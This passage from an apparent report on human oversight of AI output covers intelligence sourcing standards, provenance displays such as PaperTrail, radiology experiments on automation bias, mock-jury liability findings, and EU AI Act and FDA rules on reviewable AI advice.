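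Likelihood and confidence are easy to confuse. An analyst may think an attack is likely but have low confidence in that judgment because it depends on one informant. The directive therefore forbids giving a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. But it does not define the confidence levels, and the National Intelligence University says agencies have used them inconsistently as a result. The percentage beside an AI recommendation can be just as ambiguous.

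A companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, calls for a description of any source whose information is much older or newer than its publication date. A cockpit weather display that followed this rule would show the age of the radar scan as well as the age of the picture.

Suppose an AI system has two sources about a warehouse in a port. An informant said, in a report graded B3, that six trucks delivered crates there on 2 May. Satellite images show no fence around the building on 20 April and a fence on 5 May. The system writes: "Six trucks delivered crates to the warehouse on 2 May. A fence then appeared around it. The warehouse holds weapons. A shipment abroad is likely within weeks."

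| Sentence | Restates or infers | What the reader also needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Six trucks delivered crates to the warehouse on 2 May. | Restates the informant's report | It comes from one informant and is unconfirmed |
| A fence then appeared around it. | Restates the images, but infers "then" | The fence may have gone up before 2 May |
| The warehouse holds weapons. | Infers | Neither source shows what is in the crates |
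| A shipment abroad is likely within weeks. | Infers | Neither source mentions a shipment |

The second sentence is the hardest to check. A reader who opened the image from 5 May would see a fence and probably consider the sentence verified. To find the unsupported word, the reader has to notice that "then" is a claim about timing and compare the dates of both images with the date of the delivery.

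A version closer to the directive would be: "An informant who has usually been reliable says that six trucks delivered crates to the warehouse on 2 May. No other source has confirmed this. Satellite images show that a fence went up between 20 April and 5 May. Neither source shows what is in the crates." An analyst who has reason to suspect weapons could add a sentence that begins "We judge that", uses one of the directive's terms, and gives the reason.

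This version is about 70% longer even though it makes fewer claims, and phrases such as "an informant says" are easy to cut from a summary.

### A scorecard for AI systems

*Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) turns the directive's nine standards into MAST, a checklist for AI systems. An evaluator rates the system from "poor" to "excellent" on each standard. A summarising system could get a "good" on separating its results from their sources if it stated how many reports it had used, linked to them, and came with documents describing its data and assumptions. It would get a low rating on considering alternatives if it offered only one summary of patchy or noisy data.

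The checklist changes what some of the standards require. Under Directive 203, analysts are supposed to separate facts from judgments within a report. By the checklist's example, the warehouse summary could be rated "good" if it stated that it had two sources, linked to them and came with the documents about the system's data and assumptions, even if nothing marked its last two sentences as inferences.

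Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, tested whether people trust a system more, and work better with it, if it scores well on the checklist. They built high- and low-scoring versions of two systems and gave each participant one version.

In the first experiment, 146 airport security officers decided whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, with advice from a face-matching AI. The high-scoring version added the AI's confidence, a check for expired or altered identity documents, and a page about the AI's training data and calculations. In the second experiment, 23 government intelligence analysts had about an hour to find a terrorist plot in news reports from an invented city. The high-scoring version showed the original documents and explained how the system grouped them, while the low-scoring version showed only summaries.

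| | Officers, high-scoring version | Officers, low-scoring version | Analysts, high-scoring version | Analysts, low-scoring version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 73 | 11 | 12 |
| Users' checklist rating (9 to 36) | 26.5 | 21.0 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Trust questionnaire | 4.62 | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
| Performance | 77% correct | 75% correct | 2.82 out of 5 | 3.33 out of 5 |

The officers with the high-scoring version trusted the AI more on one questionnaire, but not significantly more on a second. They also took 13.3 seconds over each pair instead of 11.3, which works out to about 270 pairs an hour instead of nearly 320. The small difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

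It isn't clear that the officers should have trusted the AI more. It was about 95% accurate on ordinary test images but only about 56% on difficult ones, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Salehi and colleagues did not measure whether the officers' trust matched the AI's performance, and they say the link between checklist scores and appropriate trust remains an open question.

The checklist ratings are also somewhat suspect. Officers rated the high-scoring version as more accurate (2.82 out of 4, compared with 2.42), although both versions used the same algorithms. The questionnaire explained which features the participant's version had or lacked under each standard, so officers may have given a higher mark partly because they had just read about a confidence score. A hospital that asked its doctors to rate a product this way could conclude that the system was accurate because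 its features were well explained.

The experiment was too small to tell us much about whether access to original documents helps analysts. With groups of 11 and 12, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was more than two points on the five-point scale. The analysts who had the documents scored slightly lower, but this could easily be due to chance. Some people in pilot tests also misread a chart that only the high-scoring version had. They thought the size of a bubble showed a topic's importance, when it showed how often the topic appeared. The experiment does show that adding documents, scores and explanations to a screen doesn't guarantee a large improvement in analysts' conclusions.

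### A label for intelligence that no analyst has touched

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite images and maps for the US government. Breaking Defense reports that the agency puts a template reading "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) around every AI-generated product. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, speaking as the agency's director, said "no human hands" take part in making or sending these products. According to ExecutiveGov, he also said that the president, the secretary of defense and combat commanders need to understand the labels.

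A commander who sees the label can infer that no analyst looked at this product or compared it with other intelligence before it arrived, and that no analyst can explain why it identifies a shape as a missile launcher. If the model systematically makes a mistake, such as counting decoys as aircraft, other products with the same label may repeat it. The label is more useful than a disclaimer on every page because it separates these products from the ones that analysts made.

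But the label gives no error rate. Suppose a labelled product reports 14 aircraft at an airfield. That number depends on which shapes the model classified as aircraft, though it looks like a plain fact. The commander can't tell from the label whether the model is usually off by one or by six, or how it performs in snow. A longer label could include when the satellite took the image and how often the model missed aircraft or counted decoys in tests.

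A missing label is also hard to interpret. Whitworth describes the label as being for products that no person has touched, so an AI draft might no longer need it once an analyst had changed one line. As with police reports, readers would then see what looked like a human product but was mostly produced by AI. The agency could avoid this with a second label for AI drafts that an analyst has reviewed, stating what the analyst checked.

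### PaperTrail

A label applies to a whole product, whereas *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that shows where each claim comes from in an LLM's answers about scientific papers.

Before anyone asks a question, an LLM lists each paper's claims, and software finds sentences in the paper that may support them. When the user asks a question, one LLM writes an answer and another splits it into claims. The system then selects the papers' claims relevant to the question and matches them with the claims in the answer.

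The user sees the answer beside a column of cards, each showing a claim from a paper and the evidence for it. A card is teal if the answer includes the claim and red if it leaves the claim out. A bar shows the proportion of relevant claims that the answer includes. Clicking a claim in the answer highlights its card and greys out the rest of the text, apart from the supporting evidence.

Ordinary links can't show an omission, such as the missing comment about burst red cells, because there is no sentence to link from. PaperTrail extracts claims from the source as well as the answer, so a system like it could show the comment on a red card if it extracted the comment and judged it relevant. In a test on biomedical abstracts, the extraction step found 88% of the claims that human annotators had marked. A missed claim gets no card, and a user who relies on the cards has no reason to look for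 it.

Software also compares the evidence in the answer with the evidence in the papers and flags any that isn't similar enough in meaning. The researchers set a lenient threshold so that users wouldn't see too many warnings. Similarity is a weak test of support, because changing "closed" to "open" would probably make little difference to the score, as with the translated notices to pilots.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two LLM drafts of about 300 words, one comparing four papers on Mars missions and one defending a paper against critics. They used PaperTrail for one draft and an ordinary interface for the other, in an order that varied between participants. The ordinary interface had links that opened the exact source text, so the study compares detailed provenance with simple links and can't show whether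 either is better than no provenance.

Participants reported less trust in the LLM after using PaperTrail (3.68 on a seven-point scale) than after using ordinary links (4.22), but they did not edit its drafts significantly more. Average reliance, scored from 0 to 1, where 1 meant that the participant had changed nothing of substance, was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with links. Confidence in the edited text was also similar. Participants found PaperTrail harder to use.

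The lower trust may not have been better calibrated. A short answer about four papers, each 11 to 16 pages long, has to leave out most of their content, so even an excellent answer could come with a column of red cards. The designers could make the cards a better guide by putting omissions that change the conclusion at the top.

The reliance score also has a serious limitation, because it counts changed words whether or not the changes improved the draft. Suppose a draft has 170 words left after the software removes common ones such as "the" and "of". A participant who finds the draft's only serious error and corrects five words gets a score of 0.97. Someone who rewrites a third of the draft for style but leaves the error in gets about 0.67, and appears to rely on the AI much less. The researchers did not assess the quality of the edited texts, so PaperTrail may have helped people find errors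 without affecting the score.

### Why lower trust did not change the editing

Martin-Boyle and colleagues offer several explanations. Participants had about 20 minutes for each task, and more than half of them mentioned the time limit. One said, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." New questions took about 90 seconds to answer, and participants had to learn an unfamiliar screen with several panels. One participant found the screen cluttered on a small laptop.

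Time pressure probably explains much of the result, although the limit was the same for both interfaces. Participants may have had little time to act on their doubts, and PaperTrail gave them more to read in that time. The same could happen in an office with a deadline. The study may even have made PaperTrail look better than it would in an office, because the researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, including some who had rushed through without using the system's features and some who said slow responses had kept them from using it.

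The researchers also suggest that participants may have distrusted the LLM but trusted PaperTrail to warn them about the LLM's mistakes. If so, they could leave a paragraph unchanged when they saw no warning beside it. Relying on warnings this way makes sense when the checking system is reliable, but PaperTrail's warnings came from another set of AI judgments with their own errors.

Finally, some people may have edited more with PaperTrail and others less, so that the changes cancelled out. One result weakly supports this. With ordinary links, people who trusted the LLM more edited less, but with PaperTrail, trust and editing were almost unrelated. A study of 26 people is too small to settle whether two groups responded in opposite ways.

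The researchers think part of the problem was that nobody told participants whether their edits had made the text more accurate. The experiments with the simulated spacecraft suggest that it would help to train people on drafts with known errors and show them at once which ones they missed. Nobody appears to have tested PaperTrail with users trained this way.

### What a source link can and can't do

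A link helps mainly by making checking faster. If it cuts the half-minute check in the earlier example to ten seconds without making it less thorough, the break-even point falls from one error in 96 outputs to one in 288.

Some evidence suggests that links to sources help people reject wrong answers. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on an LLM's answers, right or wrong. Sources people could verify reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported appropriate reliance on right ones. Unlike an explanation, which comes from the same model as the answer, a source gives the reader something independent to compare the answer with.

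But participants in the medical-question experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues often ignored the links, especially when a diagram scored each argument. Citations can increase trust in an answer, according to research that Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite, but LLMs sometimes cite works that don't exist or misrepresent real ones.

Links to sources can cause readers to miss more errors, because the text looks more trustworthy and readers check less of it. Suppose readers without links check 30% of an AI system's claims and find 80% of the errors in those claims, so they catch 24% of all errors. If readers with links check only 20% of the claims and still find 80% of the errors in them, they catch 16% of all errors, even though each check is quicker. These figures are invented, but an organisation could measure the real ones by planting errors in practice texts with and without links and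 counting how many its staff find.

A reader who opens the link can still be misled. In the warehouse example, a system might link "The warehouse holds weapons" to the informant's report. The report mentions the right warehouse and the crates, so a hurried reader may accept it as support, although it contains nothing about weapons. A passage can also support the statement while the next paragraph removes most of that support. One participant in the PaperTrail study thought that LLM errors often came from "stripping context". PaperTrail helps by including the sentences immediately before and after each piece of evidence, but the reader still wouldn't see a warning three paragraphs later.

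An organisation should therefore test the links separately from the text. Its experts could open a random sample of 300 links and count how many lead to a passage that supports the sentence fully, partially or not at all. If 30 of the 300 failed, the true failure rate would probably be between about 7% and 14%. The organisation should tell readers this rate, because how much they can trust a link they haven't opened depends on how often the system chooses the right passage.

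For statements where an error could cause serious harm, the display should show the source passage beside the sentence without requiring a click. Pilots can tap a ClearNOTAMs summary to see the official notice, but a pilot who sees nothing wrong with the summary has little reason to tap. The 2025 experiment on factual claims, in which people did better with the AI's evidence even when they didn't see its verdict, also supports showing the evidence by default. Doing this for every sentence would clutter the page, so the designer has to choose which source passages to show.

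A display should treat the AI's inferences differently from its restatements of a source. If it links both to sources in the same way, readers will expect to find the inference stated in the source. The display could instead label the inference "AI inference", list the passages the AI used, and state any missing step in plain words, such as "Neither source shows what is in the crates." The AI may still mislabel some of its inferences as facts, so readers need practice spotting them.

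An instructor could give trainees ten AI-written sentences, each linked to a source. Four would be fully supported by their sources, three would link to a passage on the right subject that doesn't support the claim, and three would combine a fact with an inference, as "A fence then appeared" does. Trainees would underline the words in the source that support each part of the sentence. If they can't find words that support "then", they should delete it or look for another source.

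## Radiology: judging before or after seeing the AI's opinion

Trainees read an AI-written sentence before they look for words in the source that support it, so the sentence may influence what they find. A radiologist can avoid this by reading a scan and recording an opinion before seeing the AI's. Hospitals could set up their software to work this way, but it is less clear that they should, because experiments have had conflicting results on whether it helps.

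### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed how strongly an AI's opinion can sway a radiologist. They asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories, the standard grades for how suspicious a breast image looks, to 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

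| Radiologists | Graded correctly, right suggestion | Graded correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers misjudged more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. When a suggestion overstated how suspicious an image was, it swayed the inexperienced readers most. In practice, such mistakes lead to needless tests and biopsies.

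The researchers acknowledged that they did not measure how well the radiologists would have done without AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Whether the AI helps overall depends on that baseline. If inexperienced readers working alone would have graded 60% of the images correctly, a right suggestion adds about 20 percentage points to their accuracy and a wrong one takes away about 40, so the AI helps as long as fewer than a third of its suggestions are wrong. If they would have graded 75% correctly, the AI starts to do net harm at an error rate of about 8%.

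*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes the missing comparison, though for a different task. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery wall, in 20 brain scans, both with and without AI. When the AI marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called 23% of scans unremarkable, compared with 63% without the AI. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the results don't prove that the AI's false marks have no effect on experts.

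An experiment with a simulated AI that is wrong 30% of the time can show that radiologists will follow bad advice even with the image in front of them, but not how often they do so in a hospital. A real system tends to fail on particular kinds of image, whereas researchers can attach a wrong category to an image that is easy to read. Overall accuracy also depends heavily on the error rate. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the inexperienced readers graded about 62% of images correctly. If only 3% had been wrong and nothing else had changed, they would have graded about 78% correctly.

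Evidence from practice is more encouraging. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Slightly fewer cancers were diagnosed between screening rounds (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76), which suggests the radiologists were not missing many more cancers because of the AI. But the trial compared two reading procedures, so these totals don't show how often a radiologist abandoned a correct opinion because the AI disagreed.

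Such cases probably still occur. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later mammography experiment in which readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they also spent less time looking at the cancers. A radiologist who had to search the image first would at least have looked at it before the AI could draw their attention elsewhere.

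### Recording an opinion first

A hospital that wanted radiologists to judge first could have them work through each scan like this:

1. The radiologist opens the scan with the AI's output hidden.
2. The radiologist records what the scan shows, and the software saves this first reading so that nobody can change it later.
3. The software reveals the AI's findings and marks where they differ from the radiologist's.
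4. The radiologist looks at those places again and decides whether to change anything.
5. The radiologist signs the final report, and the hospital keeps both readings.

The possible drawbacks are that this takes longer and that people may cling to an opinion once they have written it down.

The idea comes from medicine, where doctors have used "cognitive forcing functions", steps that interrupt quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision. Examples include checklists, pauses before a final diagnosis and instructions to explicitly rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied these techniques to AI advice.

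The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
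|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance but left overall accuracy almost unchanged, probably because people also rejected more good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people using these designs chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately.

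The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to a 30-second wait. People found the forcing designs more complex, and tended to like a design less the more it protected them from wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs made people who enjoy effortful thinking clearly better at choosing both the ingredient to remove and its best replacement, but the improvement for other people could have been due to chance.

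### How often people change their minds

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each image. Eleven saw the AI's findings from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own.

Judging first made the radiologists somewhat less likely to agree with the AI. Those who judged first reported 65% of the findings the AI flagged, compared with 71% for those who saw the flags from the start. For life-threatening findings, the gap was only two points, perhaps because the radiologists took more care over those anyway.

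As with the meals, this independence brought both gains and losses. On findings where radiologists normally agree, the radiologists who judged first were right more often than the other group when the AI was wrong (66% vs. 62%), but less often when it was right (94% vs. 96%). Their overall accuracy was 90%, compared with 91% for the other group and 94% for the AI alone. With so few radiologists, chance could easily explain differences this small.

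Sticking to a first opinion was a more serious problem than the extra time. Both groups averaged a little over three minutes an image, but the radiologists who judged first changed their minds in only about 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. Each finding was either present or absent, so either the radiologist or the AI had to be right, and the accuracy figures imply that the AI was right about two-thirds of the time. These radiologists were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

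Four years later, Spillner and colleagues got the opposite result in their experiment on predicting which students would drop out. People who had to predict first followed the AI's wrong advice more often than people who saw the advice immediately. In the statistical model, someone who would otherwise accept half of the wrong suggestions would accept about 61% of them after predicting first. Those who predicted first changed their minds in about 35% of disagreements with the AI, and they took 16.4 minutes on average, compared with 13.8 for the other group.

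The participants were not experts and their answers had no consequences, so this result is weak evidence about radiologists. It does show that recording an opinion doesn't automatically make people defend it. Spillner and colleagues suggest that the effort of a first attempt left people more open to the AI's view. A simpler possibility is that people who have just struggled with a prediction know how unsure they are, whereas a radiologist with nine years' experience, the median in the veterinary study, feels more confident.

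What the AI shows may also matter. The dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first, but they gave up their own answer in well over half of the disagreements where one side was right. They saw a written answer with sources, which gave them something to weigh against their own reasoning. The veterinary radiologists saw only a flag and a confidence score, and with 33 findings on each image, they may not have wanted to reopen many.

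*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far experts in pathology moved from their own first judgement towards an AI's advice, on a scale from 0 (ignored the advice) to 1 (adopted it completely). If a pathologist first estimates that 30% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, the AI's estimate is 50%, and the pathologist settles on 40%, the score is 0.5. The average score was 0.51, and experts moved further towards the AI's advice under time pressure. A first reading may therefore protect radiologists less at the end of a long shift.

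On this evidence, a rule that radiologists must always judge first is hard to justify. Spillner and colleagues propose using the two-step order to learn how people's judgement complements the AI's, and perhaps keeping it in daily work only for cases where the AI's confidence is low. A hospital could have its radiologists judge first on a random tenth of scans. This would show what they decide without the AI, which the hospital needs to know to measure over-reliance properly.

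For findings where a mistake could kill the patient, the hospital could require radiologists to record their own reading of every scan before seeing the AI's opinion, then send any remaining disagreement to a second radiologist. It would have to choose these findings carefully, because the veterinary radiologists disagreed with the AI about four times per image, and no department could send all of those disagreements to a second radiologist.

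### Lists of diagnoses and step-by-step reasoning

How an LLM explains its opinion affects whether readers follow it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. All diagnosed the same 20 cases from CT or MRI images and a short description. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

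| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% for the first on the list, 80% for all five | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 25% to 31% | 63% to 80% | 30% |

The ranges in the last row depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.

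The list did badly even though doctors are taught to think in lists of possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete. If a patient has a parasite in the liver and the list contains five kinds of tumour and cyst, the radiologist may choose among the five instead of asking what is missing. This is like the omission problem with AI summaries, except that the list also looks thorough.

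Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot the AI's errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis with almost no explanation. Part of their advantage came from GPT-4 being right more often when it worked step by step. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three forms or wrong in all three, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis, and the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. That analysis leaves out the cases where the form of the advice mattered most, so it doesn't settle the question either.

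GPT-4 also made its mistakes on different cases in each form. Radiologists might have reached some of the wrong diagnoses at the top of its lists on their own, which would inflate the 63% to 80%. The gap is large enough that the lists probably misled people, but a fairer test would give every group the same wrong diagnosis.

A hospital choosing among these forms should probably start with the reasoning, because a radiologist can compare each step with the image. If the AI writes "the lesion has a smooth edge", the radiologist can look at the edge. However, the steps may not be how the model reached its answer, so a convincing chain of reasoning does not guarantee that the diagnosis is right.

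Spitzer and colleagues also cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they saw them before forming a first idea, but hardly helped afterwards. This fits the behavior of the veterinary radiologists, who rarely changed their minds. Making doctors judge first may therefore reduce the benefit of good advice as well as the harm of bad advice.

### What jurors think of a missed bleed

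A radiologist who overrules an AI also has to consider how a jury would judge the decision. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports an online experiment in which 282 adults acted as jurors in an invented case. Doctors wanted to treat a 50-year-old patient with signs of a stroke using t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can worsen bleeding in the brain, so they ordered a CT scan. The AI flagged the scan as abnormal, the radiologist reported no bleed, and the drug caused permanent brain damage.

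In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the flag. Of the 142 people who saw this version, 106 (74.7%) sided with the patient. In the other, the radiologist read the scan without the AI, read it again with the AI's result, and reached the same conclusion both times. Of the 140 people who saw that version, 74 (52.9%) sided with the patient, about the same as when the radiologist used no AI.

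The jurors seem to have given the radiologist credit for forming an independent opinion, although the radiologist missed the same bleed and the patient suffered the same harm. A procedure that protects radiologists in court may do little for patients. Bernstein, the experiment's first author, told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer but should reduce liability when the radiologist misses something. The veterinary radiologists took no longer when they judged first, but that was in a study, so Bernstein may well be right about a busy department.

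Actual juries hear lawyers and expert witnesses and then deliberate, so the percentages do not predict verdicts, but the direction of the result is still enough to influence a cautious radiologist. Suppose the AI flags a bleed and the radiologist is fairly sure it is a false alarm. Agreeing with the flag is safer for the radiologist even when it is worse for the patient. If the radiologist overrules the flag and is wrong, the hospital's records will show that the AI was right. If the radiologist agrees and is wrong, a stroke patient may go without a drug that would have helped, but may never learn why.

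Agreeing with the AI can also give a radiologist some legal protection when both miss something. In an earlier experiment by the same team, about half of the participants sided with the patient when both the AI and the radiologist had missed a bleed, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). When the researchers told participants how often the AI's "all clear" was wrong, the share fell to a third.

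Telling jurors how often the AI's flags are false might also make it less legally risky for a radiologist to overrule one. In the veterinary study, nearly half of the AI's flags were wrong according to the majority of the experts who labelled the images. A juror who knew this would have less reason to think a radiologist was careless for ignoring a flag. Hospitals should therefore measure the AI's rate of false flags on their own patients and record it.

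Dratsch told RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias. The mock-jury results suggest that this depends on what people expect to be blamed for. Radiologists will look harder at the scan if they expect blame for a careless reading, but will agree with the AI more often if they expect blame for contradicting it.

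Legal protection could also turn the first reading into a formality. A radiologist could enter "no bleed" for every scan to reveal the AI's result, much as a police officer could make a token edit to an AI draft. But an honest first reading might be used against the radiologist who wrote it. If a radiologist first writes "possible small bleed on the left", then reports "no bleed" after an all-clear from the AI, the patient's lawyer can show that the radiologist noticed the bleed but left it out of the final report. The 2026 mock jurors did not consider such a case. Radiologists who fear one may keep their first readings vague, which would make it harder for the hospital to see when the AI had changed their minds.

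## Legal requirements for user training and reviewable output

Regulators can tell makers what a display must show and employers how to prepare the people who use it. They can do this before a patient is harmed, whereas jurors judge a radiologist's use of AI afterward. European Union (EU) law will impose both kinds of requirement for some AI systems. In the US, medical-device law mostly covers the display, and aviation law the preparation of pilots.

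Suppose a company sells an LLM summariser in two versions. The ward version summarises laboratory reports, like the one with the comment about burst cells, and the flight version summarises NOTAMs. The rules for the two versions differ a good deal and depend partly on how the company describes each product.

### The EU's AI Act after the 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes a provider, which develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, from a deployer, which uses the system in its work. Here the company is the provider, and a hospital or airline is the deployer. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes an exemption for systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act would therefore not cover a summariser built solely for intelligence analysts.

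Article 4 covers training and isn't limited to high-risk systems. From February 2025, it required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that wording in July 2026. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Lawmakers argued that the stricter duty burdened organisations, especially small firms.

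The change may matter less than it seems, because the old text didn't define "sufficient" and a hospital could probably have satisfied it with a general course. But the old text did give a regulator grounds to ask whether the course had worked. Under the new text, a hospital that sends its doctors on a reasonable course has arguably met its duty even if they all fail a test with planted errors.

Three other articles are more demanding, but apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk.

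**Article 13** requires the provider to give the deployer instructions that include the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm, and the help people need to interpret its output. The company would have to publish an accuracy figure for the ward version, which the makers of the two NOTAM products have not done in their launch material. However, the article mentions performance for particular groups of people but not for particular kinds of document, so a single average might be enough, and that could hide a high error rate on complex reports.

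**Article 14** requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, and disregard or reverse its output. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system informs a person's decision, but the article doesn't specify how. A sentence in the manual would probably achieve as little as Skitka's "Verify" label, though a course that explained the bias might reduce commission errors.

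Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border work. Separate verification is important because a second crew member made no difference to Skitka's results.

Article 26 requires a deployer, such as a hospital, to follow the system's instructions for use, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act sets no minimum time for review, but "support" ought to include enough of it, since a doctor with 20 seconds for each summary can't compare it with a report that takes three minutes to read.

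None of these three articles applies yet. The European Union has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as some in hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did so partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late.

Systems on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly. One sale before the deadline extends this exemption to later copies of the same model, so the company has a reason to launch the ward version early. It would then matter a great deal whether replacing the underlying LLM counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

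### The independent-review test for US medical software

In the United States, software that lets a clinician check its advice can avoid regulation as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
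3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued new guidance on this test on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a corrected version on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency did not seek public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. The commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

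The radiology systems in the previous section are all devices because of the image condition. The ward version is more likely to avoid regulation as a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) classifies software that calculates a potassium level from a test signal as a device, but treats the reported level as ordinary medical information. Patient summaries can avoid regulation if they meet all four conditions.

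To satisfy the independent-review condition, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling include:

- its purpose, its intended users and the patients it is meant for;
- the data it needs, and how good those data have to be;
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested it, with the test results;
- the relevant facts about the individual patient, and anything unknown, such as missing or corrupted data.

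The agency also advises putting the most important information first, so that clinicians don't have to search through too much detail. None of this advice is binding, and a company may satisfy the law in another way.

A summariser that followed the last recommendation well would show the comment about burst cells. But the FDA's examples concern data missing from the patient's record, and here the LLM dropped a comment that was in the record. So the company could report every gap in the record and still sell a product that leaves out comments.

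In its guidance, the FDA does not think software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can meet the independent-review condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. It also says that urgency increases automation bias, which fits the finding that pathology experts moved further towards an AI's advice under time pressure. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can therefore avoid oversight, but not if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

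Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". A potassium of 6.1 may need immediate treatment. The ward version will probably stay outside device regulation if the company sells it for routine review, even though some doctors will open it in an emergency.

The FDA also treats a list of options as support for a clinician's judgement, and a single directive as a possible replacement for it. The evidence for this distinction is doubtful, because in the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses more often when it listed five than when it gave one. The current guidance is more relaxed, and the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and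 the software meets the other conditions.

### Aviation rules in Europe and the United States

The AI Act leaves most high-risk AI in aircraft to aviation law, so Articles 13, 14 and 26 don't apply to it directly. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules, and in 2026 the European Union extended that instruction to more kinds of aviation rule. The instruction covers the part of the Act that contains Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 26, so aviation rules need not include the deployer's duty to assign trained people.

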